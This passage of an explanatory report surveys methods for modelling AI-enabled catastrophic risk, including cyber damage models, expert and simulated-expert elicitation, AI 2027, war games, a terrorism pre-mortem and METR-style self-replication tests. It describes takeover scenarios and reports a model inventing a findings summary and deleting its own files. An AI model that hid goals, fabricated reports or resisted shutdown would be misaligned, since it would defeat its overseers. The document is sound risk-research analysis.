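| Steps independent | $62.5 million | $156 million | $93 million (149%) |
| Steps succeed or fail together | $1,000 million | $1,200 million | $200 million (20%) |

If the steps are linked but the modeller treats them as independent, the model understates the total damage by a factor of 16. It also greatly overstates AI's effect as a percentage and understates it in dollars.

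Murray and colleagues try to avoid this by asking experts for the chance of each step *given that the previous one succeeded*. In the extreme case, the right answers would be 0.5 for the first step and 1 for each of the others, which multiply to the correct 0.5. This works if the experts keep the condition in mind, which is difficult when an attack may use the same tactic several times.

Uncertainty about the steps can also be linked. Suppose an expert does not know whether defences in general are good or bad, and thinks it equally likely that the true chance is 0.4 at every step or 0.6 at every step. The average is still 0.5 per step. But the expected damage is about $20 million if all five chances are 0.4 and $156 million if all five are 0.6, which averages to $88 million. A simulation that drew the five chances separately would give an average of $62.5 million.

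The cyber models partly account for links between their inputs. Each run of the simulation takes all its numbers from one expert, so an expert's general pessimism affects every number in that run. The models do not represent other links, such as more gangs taking up a type of attack once it becomes profitable. Most current models treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. The number of possible links also grows quickly, from 10 pairs among five inputs to 45 among ten.

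Modellers can represent links with a copula, a formula that makes separate uncertain quantities tend to rise and fall together. Touzet and colleagues recommend copulas, among other tools. But somebody has to estimate the strength of each link, usually with even less data than for the quantities themselves.

### From benchmark scores to expert estimates

The fourth and fifth steps are the weakest part of the method because no data connect benchmark scores to the success of real attacks. An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), tried the approach on a single step, malware creation. The researchers chose this step because it is closely related to coding, which has good benchmarks.

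The nine cyber models use two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The modellers ranked the tasks by difficulty and used the hardest task a system can complete as a measure of its overall ability. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which several of the attacks require. The modellers admit that Cybench is a poor fit for ransom negotiations, but they used it because its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well an attacker could lock the files.

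Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to take part. Each expert estimated how likely the attackers would be to succeed at a given step if they had an AI system that could complete tasks as hard as a specified one. For every estimate, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and gave a second round of estimates. A single scenario, with ten inputs and five levels of AI ability, required 50 answers from each expert per round.

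The experts' answers varied a good deal, and much more for quantities, such as the number of gangs, than for probabilities. Disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark task got harder. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

Because making the estimates took so much expert time, the human experts made them for only one scenario, ransomware against smaller firms. For the other eight, the modellers instructed copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

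On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and they implied much smaller increases in total damage, in places by a factor of more than ten. The simulated experts also disagreed less with one another, perhaps because five instructions to one model produce less variety than nine people do. They sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable system, which should be impossible because the question stated that the system could also do all the easier tasks.

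The two groups' agreement on probabilities is mildly encouraging, but it does not show that either group is right. The tenfold gap in the total is also too large to support a decision about deployment.

### What the nine models found

In the models, estimated damage is higher in seven of the nine scenarios when attackers have the best AI of October 2025 than when they have no AI. That system could complete about 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks. Estimated damage rises further if the AI can complete all the tasks in both benchmarks. The largest relative increase for the 2025 systems is in phishing by amateurs, because the simulated experts rated AI as already helpful for researching targets and writing personalized messages.

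For ransomware against smaller firms, Murray and colleagues published the simulated experts' estimates in full. The table gives some of them, with the most likely value followed by the range that contains 90% of the simulation's results:

| | Baseline best guess | With the best AI of October 2025 | With AI that completes both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
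| Chance of spreading through the network | 65% | 70% (45–86%) | 71% (46–89%) |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.65 million | $0.70 million ($0.28–1.84 million) | $0.76 million ($0.38–1.53 million) |
| Total damage per year | $102 million | $103 million ($9 million–1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million–2.9 billion) |

The baseline total comes from multiplying best guesses, so it isn't strictly comparable with the simulated totals. Still, the range for the 2025 systems spans a factor of about 200, far larger than the difference between any two columns. The estimates are more useful for showing where the uncertainty lies than for predicting next year's losses, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

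They also used Shapley values, which divide credit among factors that act together, to work out how much each input contributed to the change in each scenario. Because the models multiply their inputs, each input's share is proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which it increased. In the invented example, suppose AI also raised the number of groups from 100 to 150. Damage would rise 3.7-fold, with 69% attributed to better success rates and 31% to the extra groups. In the nine cyber models, no single factor dominated across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. A developer who measures only whether AI makes an attack more likely to succeed would therefore miss much of the estimated effect.

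In two scenarios, spying by states and ransomware against large companies, the estimated damage fell when attackers had the best AI of 2025. The simulated experts argued that these AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall is an artefact of the method, because the baseline ranges were wide, with a long tail of high values that pulled up the average, while the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetric ranges.

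The modellers' formula for averages, (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6, shows how large this effect can be. With invented limits of $0.3 million and $1.5 million around a most likely value of $0.65 million, the average is $0.73 million. Narrowing the limits to $0.5 million and $0.8 million lowers the average by 11%, to $0.65 million. If the average estimates for attackers, attempts, success rate and damage each fell by 11% in this way, their product would fall by almost 40%, even though the most likely values had not changed.

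### Bayesian networks

A developer may care less about the expected damage in dollars than about whether a risk has crossed some limit. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose Bayesian networks for judging this. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain factors in which arrows show what influences what, and each factor has a probability for every combination of values of the factors that point to it. New evidence about one factor changes the probabilities of the others.

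Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts think there is a 20% chance that a system can run a whole phishing campaign by itself. They put the chance of intolerable losses at 40% if it can and 5% if it cannot, so the overall chance is 12%. The system then passes a red-team test that 90% of capable systems and 10% of incapable ones would pass. This result raises the chance that it has the ability to 69%, and the chance of intolerable losses to 29%. If the limit was 25%, the developer now has to act.

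The nine SaferAI models are technically Bayesian networks too, but they mostly run forwards, from a benchmark score to an amount of damage. The networks in the January proposal represent the wider system around an attack, including defences, and use several kinds of evidence. As a case study, Jackson and colleagues break AI-assisted phishing into measurable factors, such as how realistic the messages are, how well they target individuals, how much of the attack is automated and what countermeasures exist. They offer this as an illustration and do not propose a definitive threshold.

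| Question | SaferAI's scenario models | Bayesian networks for thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| How much damage might one type of attack do in a year? | Yes, with a wide range | Not their main purpose |
| Which part of the attack does AI help most? | Yes, step by step | Only as far as the network includes the steps |
| Has the risk crossed a set limit? | Yes, if the limit is an amount of damage | Yes, this is what they are for |
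| What difference do better defences make? | Not in the first nine models | Yes, if the defences are in the network |
| How do attackers and defenders react to each other? | No | No, without extensions |

Both approaches need estimates that hardly anyone can make well, and a large Bayesian network needs more of them. A yes-or-no factor with ten yes-or-no influences requires 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of influences. Standard Bayesian networks also cannot contain loops, so they cannot represent an attack that prompts a new defence, which then changes the next attack.

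### Measuring one link directly

Researchers don't need expert opinion on a link in the chain that they can measure. In biology, the randomised trial in which 153 people attempted a multistage laboratory task measured whether AI made them more likely to finish. The probability of finishing is one of the inputs required for a model of a biological attack. The trial's finding of no significant effect is stronger evidence than a panel's guess about the same question, because the participants had to do the laboratory work and not just describe it.

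But a trial of this size can easily miss an effect that would matter. Suppose half the participants had AI, and 5% of people would complete such a task without it. If AI doubled their chance to 10%, a trial with 153 people would detect the difference only about one time in five. In a model that multiplies its inputs, that undetected doubling would double the estimated harm. The trial also didn't measure how many people would attempt an attack, whether they could obtain the materials, or how far a disease would spread.

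Murray and colleagues describe an attempt by Luca Righetti and John Halstead to estimate the rest of this chain, starting from hypothetical trial results. They ask, for instance, how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would be if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science undergraduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. This is a sensible use of a trial, but the answer depends mostly on judgements about terrorists, which no laboratory study can supply.

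Cyberattacks are easier to measure because researchers can test several links at once. The UK's AI Security Institute runs tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI system can attempt an attack. Jackson and colleagues report that experts welcomed the move towards such open-ended tests. One advantage over expert estimates is that the modeller doesn't have to assume the steps are independent. If a system completes a five-step attack in 10 of 40 runs, its success rate on that network is about 25%, however much the steps depend on one another. The modeller still has to find out how typical the network is, how many criminals would use the system, and what a successful attack would cost its victims.

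Rodriguez and colleagues took a different approach in 2025, which Murray and colleagues also describe. They drew on more than 12,000 real incidents in which attackers used AI and asked experts which steps took at least 10% of the resources for an attack. They then measured how much AI reduced the resources needed for those steps. This identifies where AI helps attackers most, but that help increases the damage only if attackers use the freed resources to carry out more attacks or choose harder targets.

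Researchers can also skip the intermediate links and ask experts about the outcome. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, did this for worms, programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves. The experts' median estimate of the chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed that a particular AI capability was widely available. Their median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

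Experts who answer such a question can consider things that a chain of multiplied steps leaves out, such as defenders spending more after the first big losses. But nobody can see how they weighed these things, and two experts who give the same number may have different attacks in mind. Asking both kinds of question about the same risk would be more informative than asking either alone, because a large gap between the answers would suggest that the step-by-step model is missing something. The worm study had few participants and fragmentary evidence, so its numbers can justify testing for the capability but not much more.

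### What a safety case can take from a risk model

A safety case could use these models as evidence, but Touzet and colleagues argue that it cannot replace them, because safety cases do not aim to estimate how likely or severe each risk is. They add that estimates need scenarios to give a full picture of the risk, and that people cannot weigh a risk against a benefit using scenarios alone.

Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine estimates of probability with fixed requirements that a system must meet regardless of probability. They suggest one possible arrangement for AI, in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Guaranteeing that an AI model meets fixed requirements would be much harder, because developers do not design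 its inner workings part by part. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems that engineers could prove safe.

A developer might want to claim that ransomware gangs with access to its model would do less than $1 billion of damage a year to smaller firms. The simulated experts' estimates for 2025 systems would not support that claim with 95% confidence, because the top of the range is $1.7 billion. Most of that damage might be damage that gangs would do without AI, so the developer would also need to estimate how much its own model adds, which requires subtracting one very uncertain number from another.

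The cyber models also omit the safeguards that developers increasingly rely on. They assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system, either by getting around its safeguards or by using a model that anyone can download and alter. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the models' results by the probability that an attacker obtains such access. A safety case based on safeguards would then depend mainly on that probability, which the nine models leave out.

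### Testing the models against events

Murray and colleagues argue that an advantage of numerical predictions is that they can be shown to be wrong. If a model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold but losses stay flat, the modellers know they made a mistake. Almost any outcome would be consistent with a vague prediction of "significant" uplift.

Smaller errors would be very hard to detect. Cybercrime may cost the world about $500 billion a year, according to *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, so a 20% increase due to AI would add $100 billion. The study concludes that the data are too incomplete to reveal such an increase, because victims often don't report attacks and sources define cybercrime differently. Losses also swing from year to year even without any change in AI. In one company survey used in the cyber models, the average ransom payment fell from $2 million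 to $1 million within a year.

For *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The participants wanted to test models against past events but noted that sources differ widely on how much damage those events did. Public databases of software flaws usually do not record whether AI helped find or exploit a flaw. Developers also tend to publicise successes more than failures.

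The baseline of what attackers achieve without AI is also disappearing. Murray and colleagues could use data from a period when few criminals had useful AI. As attackers adopt AI unnoticed, researchers will no longer be able to observe that baseline. They would then have to recruit people and compare those who have AI with those who do not, which is ethical and affordable only for some of the steps.

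Individual cases can show where a model may be out of date. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited skills who used an AI coding agent in 2025 to extort 17 organisations in one month. In the baseline for ransomware against smaller firms, a gang of ten succeeds about 13 times a year. The two kinds of attack differ, and a case that makes the news is unlikely to be typical, but this one suggests that the baseline may be a poor starting point for attacks that AI carries out largely by itself. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a spying campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the tactical work.

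Even if all nine models were accurate, they would not give the total risk, because the list of scenarios is incomplete. Their sum would be a lower bound, as long as no loss was counted twice. Murray and colleagues write that their method is designed to map all possible risk scenarios for an AI model, but they also acknowledge that modellers have to select which scenarios to model. According to the companion paper, covering more of cyber risk would take many more models.

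The method has a more basic problem with catastrophes because it starts from the present rate of attacks. If amateurs never attack uranium plants today, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero. The modellers would have to invent an absolute number of future attempts. They accept that entirely new kinds of attack would need a different method, and that their estimates do not separately model rare events with extreme damage. A 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a $1 trillion attack adds $1 billion to the expected yearly damage, about ten times the whole baseline for the ransomware scenario, but a panel asked for a typical cost per attack could easily overlook it.

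Some of these weaknesses have partial remedies. The workshop participants wanted scenario-specific benchmarks, and common reporting standards so that outsiders could compare developers' tests. Better tests would reduce the guesswork in the fifth step but would not measure how many people want to attack. Murray and colleagues propose modelling extreme losses separately, linking scenarios where one criminal sells access to another, and testing simulated experts on questions with known answers. This last test is easy to run and worth doing, but such questions tend to concern ordinary events, so good results would be weak evidence of how well the simulated experts judge an unprecedented one.

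Jackson and colleagues also want independent evaluation and institutions that keep the models up to date. They suggest tiered disclosure, in which different audiences see different amounts of detail. This might give modellers access to data that companies will not publish, such as records of failed attacks and attempted misuse. These could greatly improve the estimates for common crimes, but modellers would still depend on experts' judgement about how an attack that nobody has yet attempted might unfold.

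## Written scenarios, war games and pre-mortems

Before experts can judge how likely an unprecedented attack is, someone has to describe how it might happen. There are several ways to do this:

- A written scenario sets out events in order, often with dates. Writing one tests whether a pathway is coherent, because the writer has to explain how each step leads to the next.
- In a war game, people play governments, companies or attackers and respond to one another's moves. The game can show where somebody would have to act to prevent the harm, and what might stop them.
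- In a pre-mortem, a group imagines that the disaster has already happened and works out why. This brings out the assumptions that carry the story, such as a safeguard that everyone expected to work.

None of these methods yields a probability by itself. Brookings' *Rise of the Futurists* (2020) calls the approach "possibilistic thinking". When probabilities are nearly impossible to calculate, as they are for wars fought with AI, futurists imagine outcomes outside the expected range and focus on their impact. This avoids some of the errors people make with probabilities, but it can introduce many other biases.

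Emergency planners can use scenarios without knowing how likely they are. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) uses a library of imagined AI crises to work out what resources a government would need for its response. It calls a resource "load-bearing" if it helps and has no substitute. Scenarios within one class of threat differed about as much as scenarios from different classes, so a single plan for "a cyberattack" would be too general. But a list of useful emergency resources can't show that a catastrophe is unlikely, which a safety case has to do.

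### Why detail makes a story convincing and unlikely

Suppose analysts think there is a 10% chance that a failure at the company that supplies hospital records will seriously harm patients in the next ten years. They then write a story about it, adding one detail at a time. The numbers are invented:

| Story | Chance of the new detail, given the rest | Chance of the whole story |
|---|---|---|
| A failure at the company harms patients | | 10% |
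| ...and the cause is a faulty update by the AI agent | 50% | 5% |
| ...which an engineer approved in a hurry to meet a deadline | 40% | 2% |
| ...on a night when nobody could reach the manager who could stop it | 25% | 0.5% |

The last version is the easiest to picture and probably the most convincing, because it explains how the failure got past each safeguard. But it is only a twentieth as likely as the first version, which includes every event that fits the last.

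Even professional forecasters sometimes judge a detailed scenario more likely than a broader event that includes it. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked one group of forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates.

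A developer who wants to dismiss a story can also misread the arithmetic. Even if the last version has only a 0.5% chance, the other 9.5 percentage points remain, and a safeguard designed for that exact sequence of events might do little to reduce them.

### How *AI 2027* was built

The most detailed public scenario is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose systems take over more and more of its AI research. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps using a system that its researchers suspect of pursuing its own goals, because a Chinese rival is close behind. Later systems gain control and eventually kill almost everyone. In the other ending, the company slows down, switches to systems it can monitor more easily, and stays in control.

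Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues wrote their scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people talk through or act out an imagined crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. They were not trying to reach a particular ending, and they added the hopeful branch after finishing the dark one. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text in a livelier style, which helps a scenario find readers but doesn't make it more likely.

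When the scenario came out, its writers considered 2027 the most likely year for the main events, but their median estimates were somewhat later. They thought events would probably move more slowly than in the story.

Some critics called AI 2027 science fiction. Daniel Kokotajlo told the writer Jasmine Sun that most fiction is written to entertain or to prove a point, whereas he tries to write down what he expects to happen, with dates. In 2021 he wrote a similar forecast of the next five years, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he got most of it right. Among other mistakes, he predicted that American restrictions on chip exports to China would come in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022, and he predicted a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen.

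### What the grading found

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Most of the other predictions were on pace.

| | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
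| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its closest US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall figure depends on how one averages. The team averaged over categories of prediction, such as compute or revenue, so that compute would not dominate. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions, seven of which concern compute, gives 75%. The results also depend on which version of the forecast one uses for comparison. The length of coding task that AI systems could complete 80% of the time grew at 1.04 times the pace in the team's forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on a graph the team had published with an error in it.

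In July 2026 the team raised its overall figure to about 75%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the team's forecasts to slightly earlier dates. An outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, had found that the specific predictions for August 2025 came true about a month late.

At 65% of the original pace, AI would fully automate coding in late 2027 and become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people, in mid-2029. The team expects slower growth in computing power and staff to push this period back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

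This is a good record for a forecast with so many specific claims, even though the forecasters graded their own predictions. But it is very little evidence that the catastrophe will happen. The two endings share every event up to late 2027, so the 2025 results fit both equally well. A reader who thought the catastrophic ending twice as likely as the hopeful one before the grading should still think so afterwards. Accurate predictions about pace do make it more likely that very capable systems will arrive soon, which both endings require.

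The predictions that came true were also about quantities with existing trends to extend, such as revenue and test scores. The catastrophe, however, requires a system to acquire goals its developers did not intend, hide them, and gain the means to act on them. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* observed that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. That is a little too strong, since experiments can catch some hidden misbehaviour, but a benchmark score can't establish that a model is aligned. Another commenter, in *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, pointed out that the scenario includes a warning that its predictions are less grounded after 2026, and the catastrophe comes later than that.

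OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it would pause training of its most advanced models because of safety concerns, which resembles the hopeful ending more than the dark one. This is weak evidence for the hopeful ending, because a temporary pause is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up its best system while a rival catches up.

Readers can also easily mistake a single scenario for the only possible one. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* tries to prevent this with five scenarios and ten endings, which vary mainly in how fast AI improves and how many organisations control it. Each scenario has a section on its assumptions, so a reader who rejects an assumption can see which scenarios depend on it.

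### What players' choices show

In a war game, players make the decisions that a writer would make for the characters in a written scenario. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of one such game, Intelligence Rising. Teams play governments and AI companies, choosing policies and research projects, and facilitators decide what follows. The facilitators reviewed four years of sessions for patterns.

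In the games, races between the teams were destabilising, and national and company interests were hard to reconcile. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them hold. Cybersecurity was critical to staying ahead, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

If players who want an agreement still struggle to keep one, a safety case that relies on companies slowing down together should explain how each company would know that the others had slowed down. A written scenario can easily skip this problem by having everyone cooperate.

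How often an outcome occurs in the game does not show how likely it is in the world. If 30 of the 43 sessions had ended with a lasting agreement, that would not mean a 70% chance of one, because all the sessions shared a basic design that the players could not change. The players also had no voters, shareholders or jobs to lose. Their choices could not show whether a real AI system would try to escape control, because the rules and the facilitators determined what AI could do.

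Discussion workshops are easier to organise. For *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, worked with the Privy Council Office on a workshop held in small groups. A workshop can draw out what officials know about their own institutions, but without opposing teams it can't show how a plan holds up against someone trying to defeat it.

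### A pre-mortem of a terrorist attack

In October 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center published a pre-mortem of a major terrorist attack carried out with the help of AI. The computer scientist Stephen Casper, one of its authors, explained it in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. The imagined attack causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which are similar to the figures used in some laws on frontier AI.

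The researchers picked one dramatic scenario, examined the weaknesses that could lead to it, and asked what might prevent it. They also hoped that having the analysis ready would speed up an informed discussion after an attack, and so help prevent a second one.

Casper expects attackers to use biological, chemical or cyber means, the areas that companies and government institutes already watch most closely. He thinks they would probably use either a poorly safeguarded closed model, which users can reach only through its developer, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. Removing the safeguards from an open model by further training costs at most a few thousand dollars, and about 15,000 models with their refusals removed are already online.

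For closed models, Casper describes several layers of protection:

- leave hazardous biological research out of the training data
- train the model to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones
- monitor what users ask, what the model answers and what it does over a long task
- watch for users who keep asking about dangerous subjects, and restrict them.

He considers these layers very secure, though not perfect, when developers use all of them well. He also points out that developers can't maximize both a model's usefulness and its safety, because a model that helps with legitimate virology can probably help with dangerous virology too. Open models have far fewer reliable protections.

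The pre-mortem is most useful for finding an assumption that a developer could overlook. A safety case may show that a company's own model is well protected, but an attacker can use a different one. Casper estimates that open models are about six months behind the best closed ones and expects an open model to match the hacking ability of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. That prediction is specific enough to check, unlike his forecast that "something's eventually going to happen", which has no date.

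Terrorists may also prefer simpler means. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* notes that guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Groups tend to keep to methods that work, because a failed experiment wastes scarce resources and embarrasses them. A scenario in Breaking Defense (2026) describes militants who use AI to learn how to operate a captured machine gun, which they then use to capture more weapons.

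Some groups already use AI in this way. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* draws on interviews with 27 former Boko Haram members, who described using leading AI systems to deploy captured weapons, study failed attacks and develop tactics. None of the known cases had become a mass-casualty attack. The article also reports that the US Government Accountability Office got viable plans for bombings and attacks on the power grid from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. These are closed systems, so either their protections are weaker than Casper suggests, or developers have focused those protections on biology and hacking.

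A conventional bombing can kill more than 50 people, so one planned with AI could meet the pre-mortem's definition without following any of the routes Casper expects. Overlooking other scenarios is a common risk of studying one vivid scenario in depth. According to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, senior officials under President George W. Bush were so preoccupied with hostile states such as Iraq that they discounted al-Qaeda as a threat. After the attacks of September 2001, the anthrax letters greatly influenced their thinking about what might come next.

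### Why detailed stories are rare

In Paul Christiano's *AMA* (2021), an online question-and-answer session, the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda asked why people had written so little about exactly how AI might cause an existential catastrophe. Christiano, who had written several stories about how this might happen, offered some guesses.

He replied that anything concrete is almost certain to be wrong, so people doubt that it is useful and write something vaguer. A story written in a reasonable amount of time will also contain mistakes that are obvious to someone with the right background, which is demoralising, particularly if readers use them to dismiss the writer's whole view. The work is slow and hard, and it is unclear what anyone would do with the result. Many people interested in the subject also expected AI to improve so suddenly that there was not much of a story to tell.

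Nanda was surprised that it was unclear how such stories were useful, because he had assumed that researchers chose their projects with a particular catastrophe in mind. Christiano answered that most researchers have views on narrower questions, such as how explicitly an AI system will represent its preferences. A story shows how such guesses could combine to produce a good or bad outcome, but the more guesses it includes, the more likely it is to be wrong. The term "threat model" added to the confusion, because some participants used it to mean one type of threat and others used it to mean a map of all of them.

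Christiano's own stories differed from his best predictions. In one of them, people fix every problem that their AI watchdogs can explain, and the remaining problems are too complicated for humans to understand. He thought it more likely that the remaining problems would be fairly obvious and that institutions would still fail to deal with them. A writer may reasonably choose the less likely story to isolate a difficulty, but a safety case built around it would miss the failure he considered more likely.

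*AI 2027* overcame some of these obstacles with a full-time team and many reviewers, and readers could later check its dated predictions against events. The AI Futures Project has since published other scenarios, including one by Alex Kastner about the head of an AI company who quietly takes over the world.

### Turning a story into a test

Another use for such stories is to decide what to test, as METR does. Beth Barnes described an early version of this approach in 2023, before her evaluation team took that name. For each new generation of models, the team would:

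1. Find the most plausible way the model could cause an existential catastrophe, and ask why a belief that it was safe might be wrong.
2. Work out which properties the model would need for this to happen, and design a test or threshold for them.
3. If the model lacked them, rule out that group of stories and start again with the next generation.

The team's first test asked whether a model could copy itself to new computers, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, including after further training to do so. Barnes chose this test because many of the plausible stories included such a stage. She also expected models to reach this stage before some of the others. For instance, a model should be able to make a small change to the program that runs it before it can redesign itself to become far more capable.

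When several stories require the same step, that step is a bottleneck, and testing for it avoids much of the problem that each detailed story is unlikely. If five mutually exclusive stories each have a 1% chance and all require a model to copy itself, a test for self-copying covers a combined risk of 5%, whether the model starts from a stolen copy or an unnoticed customer account.

The test result was clear for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time. The model set up a second copy of itself to search some code. When the search returned nothing, the copy invented a summary of findings and sent it to the first. The model also tended to delete its own files. It did not refuse the tasks, so the team's confidence at that point rested on the model's incompetence.

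Turning the story into a test still requires a lot of judgement. Researchers couldn't let a model defraud real people, so a person had to invent the victim's replies, and a different reply might have led to a different result. A person also had to decide whether the model had succeeded at tasks that a program couldn't score. Barnes acknowledged that this made the tests expensive and subjective, and she proposed written procedures to limit the testers' discretion. Testers could also correct a model's mistakes one by one and see whether it then finished the task, which would show how close it was to succeeding.

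Barnes named two stories that skip this stage: a model with narrow scientific skill that helps someone make a biological weapon, and a chatbot that pushes very large numbers of users in the same direction. A model could fail her first test completely and still be dangerous in either way.

Repeating the exercise for every generation of models makes sense because prediction is difficult, and the story only has to be right about the next few models. But people then have to invent new stories as fast as companies release models, and once a model passes the test, they can no longer use that test to rule the story out.

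## What a simulation of an AI catastrophe would need to contain

A written scenario follows one sequence of events. A simulation would start from a description of the world, let AI systems and people act in it, and run many times to show how often events end in catastrophe. Nobody has built one for AI. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) finds that researchers still have no coherent framework for modelling even societies made up only of AI agents.

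AI could, for example, play a part in a nationwide power cut in Britain. An attacker might use an AI system, a system might act on its own, or grid operators might rely on one that is wrong. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) rates a national power cut as unlikely, but catastrophic because it can set off a "domino effect" in water, communications and transport. A simulation of a power cut involving AI would need nine components: the AI systems, their deployment, human actors, targets, defenders, the spread of damage, recovery, time, and a definition of catastrophe.

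### The AI systems and their deployment

The modeller has to describe what the AI systems can do, how often they make mistakes, and what they tend to do without instructions. Capability evaluations supply data on abilities, and simulated deployments supply some data on behaviour. Abilities tend to rise together. Jackson and colleagues observe that a model that is useful for creating malware is probably useful for evading detection too. A simulation that draws each ability separately will therefore too rarely produce a system that is good at everything. A simulation that includes only abilities will contain only deliberate power cuts and miss accidental ones, such as a power cut that begins when an operator trusts a faulty AI forecast.

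Deployment covers the number of copies, their permissions and tools, and their users. Developers know much of this about their own products but publish little of it. Suppose 20 electricity and water companies each use an AI assistant that has a 1% chance per year of making a serious mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all 20 companies suffer one in the same year is practically zero. If the companies all use the same model and the mistake comes from a flaw in it, that chance could be as high as 1%. A simulation with a single copy would give the same result in both cases.

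### People, the grid and its defenders

The human actors include attackers, grid engineers, officials and the public. Past crimes give some idea of what attackers want, but nobody knows how many people would try to cause a national power cut if it became easy.

Accounts of AI risk often leave out how the public would react. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. In one such account, AI systems come to run society and nobody challenges them. A simulation of a power cut that left out people's reactions could overstate or understate the harm. Engineers may improvise a repair that isn't in any plan, and households may hoard fuel and leave hospitals without any for their generators.

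Engineers have good models of the grid itself. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes simulations on standard test grids with 14 and 300 connection points, and a model of cascading failures on a municipal grid that its makers checked against interviews with experts. Much less is known about how water, phone and transport companies depend on electricity and on one another. The UK government's response to an investigation of a power failure, *NESO’s North Hyde report*, warns that these dependencies are becoming more complex. A simulation of the grid alone could count the customers without electricity but would miss the delay when repair crews cannot phone one another.

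Attackers and defenders both learn from attacks. Suppose attackers try once a month and have a 10% chance of success each time. Over a year they will succeed 1.2 times on average. If the defenders cut the chance to 2% after the first success, the average falls to about 0.8. But the chance of at least one success stays at 72%, because the defenders improve only after the first success. If attackers also learn, so that their chance rises by one percentage point after every failure, the chance of at least one success is 87%.

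A static model would therefore overestimate the damage from frequent small attacks, but it might underestimate the risk of a single catastrophic one. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) derives a related result for finance. In its mathematical model, AI that helps with detection and response reduces ordinary losses, but only AI that helps with prevention lowers the risk that the whole system fails irreversibly.

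*Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) reports 100 simulated attacks on one computer network, defended by an AI that had learned by trial and error. The defender usually recovered at least partly after 300 time steps, but in 16% of the attacks the network's resilience fell by about twice as much as the average. A modeller who used only the average would miss these attacks, which are the most likely to matter in a catastrophe.

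### Spread, recovery and time

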